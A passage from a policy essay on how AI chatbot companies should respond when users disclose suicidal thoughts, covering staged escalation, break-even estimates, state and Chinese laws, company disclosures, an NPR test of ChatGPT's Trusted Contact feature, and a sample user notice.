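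However, someone who agreed in March may refuse in October. Always honoring the later refusal would mean the directive adds little to asking during the crisis, but never honoring it could leave the user unable to remove a contact who has since become violent. A company could let users remove a person immediately, while withdrawing permission to call an ambulance during an apparent crisis would take effect a day later. Users would have to know about the delay when they signed up. Even some opponents of coercion might accept this, because users would be binding themselves.

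Getting people to fill in a directive is harder. Directives can help some users, but if only 5% filled one in, the company would still need a default for the other 95%. People with nobody to name would probably be among those who left it blank, and they may need help most. A company could ask everyone the questions at sign-up, but someone who wants a recipe would click through them without much thought. It might do better to ask a few days after a user has mentioned suicidal thoughts, when the questions would make sense to them.

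### Combining the approaches in stages

The four approaches suit different degrees of danger, so a developer can start with the least intrusive and go further only when that isn't enough, as 988 counsellors must. The chatbot would ask about suicide and listen. It would offer a safety plan to anyone with suicidal thoughts and a referral to anyone who might use one. If the danger grew, it would offer to help the user message someone they trust. The company would consider escalating without the user's consent only during a suicide attempt, if at all.

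But someone has to decide when one stage ends and the next begins, and a badly chosen threshold can undo the benefit. *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a bill called the PAUSE Act that sets unusually exact thresholds. When a user first made a "credible crisis expression", a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm themselves or others, the chatbot would have to show a warning and the 988 number. After a second such expression within 72 hours, it would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The moderator would then follow the company's own policy, which might mean resuming the chat, closing the account or notifying "appropriate contacts or authorities".

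The bill would require the company to judge statements in context, not just search for keywords, and would bar it from describing the pause as a punishment or telling users how high their risk was. Its sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, provides crisis services and argues that chatbots can't give people in crisis the care they need.

The threshold is poor because it depends on how often people disclose suicidal thoughts, not on what they say. Someone who wrote once that an attempt was under way would get a warning, while someone who mentioned on Monday and again on Tuesday a long-standing wish to die would be cut off. The first warning would also tell users that a second disclosure would stop the chatbot from replying, which gives them a reason not to make one. The bill had passed the Assembly and reached the Senate by 21 May 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026).

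A company can set better thresholds by basing them on what the user reports now, such as a plan for tonight or an attempt in progress, rather than on a prediction of what the user will do. Even then, the last stage affects all the earlier ones, because anyone it deters from mentioning suicide also gets no safety plan or referral.

### When escalation costs more lives than it saves

A break-even calculation, here with invented numbers, shows how much it matters if escalation deters people from speaking. Suppose that 100,000 people tell a chatbot they are suicidal, and 1,000 of them are in acute danger. The company escalates all 1,000 cases, which lowers each person's risk of death by 2 percentage points and averts 20 deaths. But the policy also deters another 10,000 people from telling the chatbot they are suicidal.

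break-even value of a conversation = deaths averted ÷ people deterred = 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2 percentage points

If talking to the chatbot would have lowered the risk of death by more than 0.2 points for each person who stayed silent, the policy causes more deaths than it prevents.

In the study of 80,000 people who filled in a depression questionnaire, about 0.3% of those who thought about death or self-harm almost every day died by suicide. If the 10,000 silent people faced the same risk, a conversation would have to prevent two-thirds of their deaths to be worth 0.2 points, and no brief form of help is known to do that.

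The example also assumes that the company finds exactly the right 1,000 people. In the second row below, the company uses a test as accurate as the published algorithms, which catch 45% of cases and wrongly flag 5% of everyone else. In the third row, one false alarm in ten also leads to an involuntary hospital stay that raises the person's risk of death by 1 percentage point, as such stays did in Pennsylvania for patients whose hospitalization was a judgement call.

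| Assumption | Net deaths averted | Break-even value of a conversation | Share of a 0.3% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company finds all 1,000 and nobody else | 20 | 0.2 points | 67% |
| It finds 450 and makes 4,950 harmless false alarms | 9 | 0.09 points | 30% |
| The same, but some false alarms do harm | About 4 | 0.04 points | 13% |

A good conversation might prevent 13% of deaths, so under the last assumption escalation could easily cause more deaths than it prevents. The result also depends heavily on how many people the policy deters. If it deterred 1,000 people instead of 10,000, the break-even values would be ten times higher. All three would then exceed the entire 0.3% risk, so escalation would save lives in every row. But people who fear escalation may be in more danger than average. If their risk were 2%, removing even a tenth of it through conversation would lower their risk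 by 0.2 percentage points.

Researchers have measured very little of what this choice depends on. Counsellors at 988 centres judged that about 3.4% of calls between 2019 and 2023 involved imminent risk, but nobody knows how many of those callers would have died without help. No study has estimated how an alert from a chatbot company changes a user's risk. The nearest estimate, from Pennsylvania, concerns hospital admission. Surveys show that some people fear what will happen if they disclose suicidal thoughts, but don't measure how many stayed silent. Nobody has measured how many deaths chatbot conversations prevent.

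### Who should decide

Better data would settle only some of these questions. A trial could measure how many people a policy deters. But deciding how many needless police visits are acceptable to prevent one death, or whether a company may deceive someone to save their life, is a moral judgement, and expertise in suicide gives nobody the final word on it.

Clinicians know the evidence and have seen many crises, but they disagree about risk assessment and hospital admission. Their methods also rely on someone being responsible for the patient. Some clinicians distrust AI companies too much to let them choose the approach. In Psychiatric Times (2025), Frances argued that a safe ChatGPT would have to be less engaging and less flattering, and would therefore make less money.

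People who have been suicidal know how it feels to receive a crisis response. UMass Chan Medical School's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Support* (2026), a tip sheet for researchers, recommends designing AI tools with people whose experience ranges from acute to chronic suicidal despair. The range matters because someone who is grateful for a rescue and someone whom police injured during one will give a company opposite advice.

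The companies hold the data and can change a rule in a day, but they also bear the costs of a lawsuit or a less popular product. They do consult outside experts. In 2025, EMARKETER's *OpenAI plans to add new mental health safeguards for ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI was working with 90 psychiatrists, paediatricians and general practitioners. OpenAI also has an expert council on well-being and AI, and Anthropic works with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. These experts only advise, and unless a company publishes the advice it rejects, the public can't judge how much influence the experts have.

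Legislators have the best claim to settle the moral questions because they answer to voters. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in American states that year, 16 of which became law. But a law can keep a weak idea in force for years. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* discusses laws that require evidence-based detection, a term that fits software for spotting suicidal messages much better than software for predicting attempts.

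Companies also help write the laws. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's role in negotiating a law on chatbots and children, while the Office of Senator Steve Padilla emphasises the role of families and children's advocates. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to word state rules to exempt some of their main products.

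A reasonable division of labour would have legislators decide when a company may override a user's wishes. Clinicians and people who have been suicidal would write and revise the responses together, and someone independent of the company would check the results.

### The Partnership on AI workshop

Partnership on AI made the broadest attempt so far to share these decisions at a workshop on 5 and 6 March 2026. More than 50 people attended, including clinicians, researchers, people who had self-harmed or been suicidal, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Crisis Text Line and the American Psychological Association also took part. Participants discussed whether a chatbot should actively keep a conversation going with someone in crisis, and whether it should ever escalate beyond offering a link to a crisis line.

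Saltz and Leibowicz report six directions that emerged:

- tests shared across the industry, so that companies stop marking their own work
- common best practices for before, during and after a crisis
- a trusted third party to hold sensitive conversations and let researchers study them
- better warm handoffs from chatbots to people
- a central role in design for those affected, such as adolescents at risk
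- a permanent advisory group

These would make approaches much easier to compare, but a developer would still have to choose between them. Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist*, published the week after the workshop, promised three to five best practices on points where people already agreed. Giving crisis resources is an obvious candidate, but escalating without consent is not, so each company may still have to make that decision, the hardest one, itself.

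In its follow-up on how companies handle suicide and self-harm, Partnership on AI sorts current responses into six common types. It also lists several problems companies have yet to solve, including what to do for users who would rather talk to an AI than accept a handoff, and how to measure the outcomes that matter.

Who attended the workshop and where it was held may have shaped its agenda. OpenAI hosted it in its New York offices, and the organisers did not initially focus on liability or enforcement. Participants could use what they heard but could not attribute it without consent, which probably made company staff more candid but also makes it harder to hold them to what they said. The organisations that Saltz and Leibowicz thank include none of the services that promise never to send help without the person's consent, although the list is incomplete. The permanent group will need to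 include some of these services to discuss escalation fairly.

### Age, country and product

No single policy would suit every user. For teenagers in California, legislators have already made part of the choice. Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, will require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Checking ages would reduce every user's privacy, while protecting everyone as a minor would treat adults as children. Where the law allows, a company could still treat 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds differently, for example by letting older teenagers choose which adult to involve.

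Whether an approach can work depends partly on the country. Referral requires a crisis line that answers in the user's language, and escalation depends on who responds. In some countries attempting suicide is still a crime, so a company that called the police might expose the user to prosecution. Saltz and Leibowicz note that 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries, yet the workshop concentrated on English-language and mostly American evidence. Partnership on AI also warns that the rules in different places may conflict. In addition to a translator, a company therefore needs someone who knows the local services and laws to adapt its policy.

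The type of product also matters because it affects what the user has agreed to. People open a general assistant for almost anything and usually haven't agreed to how it will handle a crisis, so its default should be the least intrusive approach. Escalation is much easier to justify in a clinical tool that a therapist provides, because the tool can collect an address, an emergency contact and a safety plan at the first appointment, and the therapist can follow up.

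Companion apps are the most difficult, because the character's role can get in the way of honest help. A company could have the character step aside for a plainly labelled assistant, as long as the switch doesn't feel like a second abandonment. These categories also overlap. The California committee points out that ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companions, because they remember earlier chats and use emotional language.

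### What a fair trial would need

A company could compare policies directly by assigning users to them at random. One group might get a crisis number and a polite end to the conversation. A second might get a conversation, a safety plan and help making contact. A third might get the same help, plus escalation if an attempt was under way. In every group, the chatbot would have to ask about immediate danger and urge anyone who had started an attempt to call an ambulance.

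If researchers assign people to policies only after they mention suicide, they miss everyone who kept quiet because of the policy, and the break-even calculation depends on how many people did. They therefore need two trials. In the first, they would assign ordinary users to different policies, describe each policy truthfully and prominently, and count how many people in each group later disclosed suicidal thoughts. If 0.15% of users normally disclose such thoughts in a week, a trial with about a million users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a one-tenth fall in that rate. Each group would be less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

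The second trial would follow people who had disclosed. If 1% of them would attempt suicide within three months under one policy and 0.9% under another, detecting the difference would take about 148,000 people in each group. If 59% never answered the follow-up, as in the Koko trial, it would take about 360,000 in each group. Measuring deaths would take millions of people, so researchers would have to measure attempts instead, and check users' own reports against hospital records where users had allowed it. They should also count how many people reached other help and how many were harmed by an unwanted intervention.

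People can't give proper consent to research in the middle of a crisis, so the company would have to ask them beforehand. Those who agreed might trust the company more than other users do, so the results might not apply as well to everyone else. An independent board should be able to stop the trial early, and researchers outside the company should hold the data and publish the results whatever they are. The third party that the workshop participants proposed could do this. Teenagers would need a separate trial, because their parents' involvement changes both the policy and the consent.

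Models change every few months, but the comparison can still be valid if the company updates every group at the same time. Publicity is a bigger problem. If police injured one user after an alert, people in every group would read about it, and even users in groups without such alerts might stop talking. Comparing individuals would then underestimate how many people escalation deters. To capture this effect, a company could introduce a policy region by region in random order, as the second ED-SAFE study did with emergency departments.

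## Telling users which approach a chatbot follows

A trial of different policies would have to describe each policy truthfully to the people it covers. A company can do that without a trial. Someone deciding late at night whether to tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts might want to know:

- What will the chatbot do if I mention suicide, and why?
- What does the company's software look for?
- Who else may read this conversation or hear about it?
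- How well does any of this work?

A company can answer one of these questions without answering the others. For example, a crisis banner shows the user that software flagged something, but not whether an employee will now read the conversation. People who fear the police or a hostile relative care most about who else may find out.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, allows a company to offer a "companion chatbot" only if it has a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The protocol must include a notice referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and the company must publish details of the protocol online. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like replies, meet a user's social needs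 and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that only handle tasks such as customer service, but it may well cover a general assistant that remembers its users.

Of the four approaches, SB 243 requires only referral. A company could also add safety plans, alert relatives or promise adults never to call anyone. The law doesn't specifically require the company to tell users which of these it does.

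From July 2027, companies must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The only figure they have to give is the number of referral notices they issued, which is a poor measure of how well detection works. The classifier in the earlier example would show 11,410 banners a week for every million users, about 10,000 of them by mistake. The 75 people it missed would not appear in the report. An earlier version of the bill required regular outside audits, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final law does not.

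Companies must also describe their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". Read literally, this wording implies that a chatbot should not discuss suicide, which would rule out asking whether a user is in danger or writing a safety plan in the chat. Legislators may have meant only harmful replies, and the provision requires companies to report their protocols without itself banning discussion of suicide. But it gives a cautious company another reason to have its chatbot refuse to discuss the subject.

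New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including a notice that refers the user to a crisis service. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law doesn't define "reasonable" beyond that referral. Companies must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not communicating with a human, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The reminder need not mention that a human may read the conversation later.

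Other states have passed similar laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by mid-2026, although it names only eleven. It describes a crisis protocol as recognising suicidal thoughts and directing users to help. Laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026).

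Oregon's law comes closest to requiring companies to disclose which approach they follow. The Oregon Legislature's summary describes a published, evidence-based protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* adds that companies must explain each year how clinical best practice guides the conversation if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. A company would therefore have to justify ending the chat at that point or explain how its chatbot continues it.

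Adam's Law, California's newer statute, requires more openness, but only about users under 18 and mostly from July 2027. When a company determines that a child is at credible and imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line, or both, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). It should not notify the parent if that could put the child in serious danger. Lecher reported that the law obliges companies to alert parents, but it usually lets them choose the crisis line instead. The exception is when a company knows from the conversations that a child has seriously self-harmed, in which case it must notify a parent if practicable. An earlier version required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours, according to a California Legislature analysis.

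Under Adam's Law, a company must warn children with linked accounts that it may notify a parent of signs of danger, and must tell them when it does. By 2028, companies must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. Larger companies will also need independent audits, the first by January 2029, and must publish a summary of the results. Of the laws described here, this one would give the public the most information about how well a chatbot's protections work. After notifying a parent, a company must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, but the law doesn't specifically require it to tell the child it is keeping them.

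Laws for minors can also restrict an approach without naming it. Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from trying to treat a child's mental health, unless the product is a regulated medical device. It doesn't specify whether helping a teenager write a safety plan counts as treatment, so a cautious company might leave out the plan and give only a phone number.

*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that New York will have its own law on chatbots and minors from January 2027. The original bill, *S. 9051* (New York State Senate, 2026), would have barred chatbots from asking minors unsolicited questions about their emotions or using health information a minor had shared more than 12 hours earlier. A chatbot that helped a 16-year-old write a safety plan on Monday could not have mentioned it on Wednesday. Legislators amended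 the bill before the governor signed it, so the original wording is not a guide to what New York now requires, but it shows how a safety law could block follow-up.

China's rules on human-like companion services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, require escalation. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates them in full. Companies must ask users for information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, the company must step in and promptly reach the guardian or emergency contact. The article requiring this makes no exception for an adult who objects or a child whose guardian is dangerous, and it doesn't require the company to tell the user about contacting anyone. A companion service in China therefore can't adopt the non-coercive approach. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion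 and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules exclude services such as question answering and work assistants if they involve no continuing emotional interaction, and the rules probably don't apply to foreign companies.

### What Anthropic tells Claude's users

Anthropic's published protocol uses much of SB 243's wording, so the company probably wrote it at least partly to comply. It outlines what Claude does and what the software looks for. Claude should respond with empathy, refer users to trained people and encourage them to contact someone they trust.

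Anthropic calls this approach evidence-based several times. The protocol lists in-house expertise, outside partners, "evidence-based frameworks" and industry practice as the basis for it, but doesn't name the frameworks or cite a study. Helping people feel heard and less isolated is consistent with crisis-line research, but that research tested human counsellors. For results, the protocol refers readers to a separate blog post about evaluation.

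The protocol is least informative about concerns that reach Anthropic in other ways, such as a report from a worried friend. Anthropic then follows internal procedures that use "evidence-based methods" to judge how specific and imminent the risk is. Staff can judge whether a threat is specific by reading it, but no method predicts well whether someone will act within a day, so "evidence-based" overstates how well staff can judge imminence. Users also can't learn from the protocol what staff may do next. If a woman's sister reports her messages, the woman can't tell whether Anthropic might write to her, close her account or call someone.

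The help page is easier to understand. Anthropic explains there that a separate detection system triggers the banner, and that using or ignoring the resources doesn't affect the user's account. After a banner appears, another won't appear for about two hours. A user who dismisses it and feels much worse an hour later therefore depends on Claude to bring up help again.

The help page's heading "Your Claude activity stays private" could easily lead a frightened user to conclude that no employee will read a flagged conversation. Anthropic doesn't promise this in either document. Under that heading, it promises only that it doesn't send conversations to helplines or Koko. Neither document includes an error rate for the detection system or Anthropic's reasons for choosing referral and safety planning over other approaches.

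The page also covers whether a helpline will contact anyone else, a question Claude must handle carefully. Its answer is "Generally, no", with an exception for immediate, serious risk and a suggestion to ask the helpline about its policy. This is accurate for most callers, but someone at imminent risk would need more detail.

### NPR's search for Trusted Contact

OpenAI's announcement of Trusted Contact, an opt-in feature that alerts a friend or relative, answers more of the user's questions than Anthropic's documents do. It explains that staff review flagged conversations and describes what the contact will receive. But the announcement is on the company's website, so it helps only the people who find it there.

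In September 2026, the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee looked for ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). Chatterjee already used ChatGPT but had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had an editor or several other users. When a colleague, Megan Lim, opened a new account, the app asked her to pick a voice but didn't mention Trusted Contact. When she asked about it, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. After Chatterjee insisted, it acknowledged the feature and said that users must set it up in advance.

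OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work with ChatGPT's voice mode, but that in typed chats ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone with suicidal thoughts. The test was small and used one new account, so it can't show how often ChatGPT gives the wrong answer. It does show that a user can ask the right question and still get a false reply. OpenAI reported "good adoption" of the feature, but the public can't learn how many users have a contact, how often staff send alerts, or how often those alerts are mistaken.

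### When to tell people

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer Trusted Contact to everyone before an emergency. Only sign-up comes before every disclosure, so a company that may contact someone without the user's agreement should say so then. But people who want help with a spreadsheet will skip a page about suicide. Most of them will read about one sentence, which should say who may read conversations and link to the rest.

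A settings page suits choices that users may want to change, such as whom to name as a contact. It can also permanently house the full policy. It is a bad place for a warning, because people who don't know a feature exists have no reason to look for it.

If a chatbot explains its approach when people first mention suicide, they will see why the information matters and can decide how much more to say. By then, however, the software may already have flagged the conversation, and they may be too upset to take in much. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found Trusted Contact easy to set up, but told NPR that it might have been harder if she had been very upset. People in her focus groups, who had been suicidal, wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly.

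Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, said that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to name a contact because they believe they are a burden. A prompt to name someone won't remove that belief, whether it appears at sign-up or during a crisis. The company should therefore tell users what happens if they name nobody, so that they don't think they must choose a contact before they can talk.

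Explaining the chatbot's approach only when users ask doesn't burden those who don't want to know, but it works only if the answer is right. A model can't reliably infer its company's policy from training data, because the data may predate the policy. The company should give the model the current policy and test whether it answers correctly in both voice and text.

A chatbot should probably explain its approach in one sentence at sign-up and in a short notice when the user first mentions suicide, with the details in settings. If it learns that an attempt is under way, it should urge the user to call an ambulance before explaining anything about privacy.

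### Whether a warning keeps people quiet

A company might argue against drawing attention to alerts because people who know about them will say less. The opposing argument is that people who discover an alert afterwards will stop trusting the chatbot, and perhaps other sources of help. Both arguments are plausible, and research on confidentiality gives some idea of how much less people might say if they knew about alerts.

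In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care* (1997), Carol Ford and colleagues randomly assigned 562 American teenagers to hear one of three recordings of a visit to the doctor, in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or didn't mention it. Of the teenagers who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% of those who heard none. The exceptions had more effect on willingness to return, which was 72% after the complete promise, 62% after the promise with exceptions, and 53% when the doctor didn't mention confidentiality.

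In that study, an honest notice did better than no notice but worse than a promise without exceptions. The teenagers were imagining a visit to a doctor, not a suicidal crisis, and the study recorded only what they said they would do. Chatbot users may also start with different assumptions. Many feel that the chat is private and may not welcome a notice about staff review. Others already expect the worst, just as many adults worry that calling 988 will bring the police. An accurate notice should reassure these users, so its overall effect could be to raise or lower disclosure.

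Ford's figures also show when hiding the exceptions might appear to work. Of every 1,000 people who hear a promise with no exceptions, 720 would return, compared with 620 who hear an honest one. The false promise therefore keeps more people unless at least 100 of the 720, or 14%, leave after learning the truth. If the company sends alerts about only 1% of users, few will learn the truth from their own experience. The argument from trust then depends on other people hearing about the alerts, which a company should expect if its product has more than a billion users.

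Some people who had an unexpected visit from the police told Leigh and colleagues that they no longer trusted crisis lines, which supports the second argument. Because these people experienced both the surprise and the visit, their accounts can't separate the effects of the two. A warning might have made them feel less betrayed but just as frightened of the police.

Surprising a user during the conversation can also do harm. A draft of China's rules would have required a human to take over the chat when a user clearly brought up self-harm. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a person suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The final rules omit this requirement.

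Even if keeping alerts secret led more people to speak, it would take a decision away from them. Someone with a dangerous relative can't direct an alert to a safer person if they learn about it only afterwards. A company should therefore tell users about its alerts in advance, even if some people then say less, and should limit this effect by keeping the exceptions few and precisely defined.

The length of the explanation also matters, because a long one can suggest that there is more to fear. In *Confidentiality Assurances in Surveys* (1992), Eleanor Singer and colleagues found that people were less willing to answer a survey when the request came with an elaborate assurance of confidentiality.

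### A sample notice

The notice below is for adults in the United States and would appear when a user first mentions suicide. It is written for a hypothetical company that lets staff review flagged chats and that calls emergency services without the user's consent only during a suicide attempt.

> You can talk to me about suicide. I'm an AI, and I can't call anyone for you. I'll ask whether you're in danger now, and I can help you make a safety plan or find someone to talk to. Software checks chats for signs of suicide risk, but it misses some people and flags others by mistake. Our staff may read a chat that it flags. They won't contact anyone about your safety without your agreement, unless you tell us that a suicide attempt has begun and we know where you are. If they contact anyone, we'll tell you. We don't yet know whether talking to me makes people safer. If you might act on suicidal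 thoughts soon, call or text 988, or call 911.

A company with a different policy would need to change the sentence about contacting others, and a version for teenagers would need to mention any alerts to parents. Before using the notice, the company should show it to people who have been suicidal and ask them who could read their chat and who might hear about it. If many answer incorrectly, the company should revise the wording.

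| Sentence | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| You can talk to me about suicide. | Someone who expects a refusal may not try a second time. |
| I'm an AI, and I can't call anyone for you. | A user in danger should not wait for help that nobody has sent. |
| I'll ask whether you're in danger now… | This describes the approach in terms of what the user will see: questions, a plan and a referral. |
| Software checks chats… | Users should know about the scanning, and should not take the absence of a banner to mean that they are safe. |
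| Our staff may read a chat that it flags. | Many people confide in a chatbot because they think no human will see what they write. |
| They won't contact anyone about your safety… | An exact exception lets someone with long-standing suicidal thoughts see that it doesn't apply to them tonight. |
| If they do, we'll tell you. | The user can correct a mistake, warn of a danger at home or prepare for someone to arrive. |
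| We don't yet know whether talking to me makes people safer. | No trial has shown that it does, and users in one survey valued honesty about limits above warmth. |
| If you might act on suicidal thoughts soon… | It gives the most urgent step last, next to the box where the user types, and includes texting for people who won't phone. |
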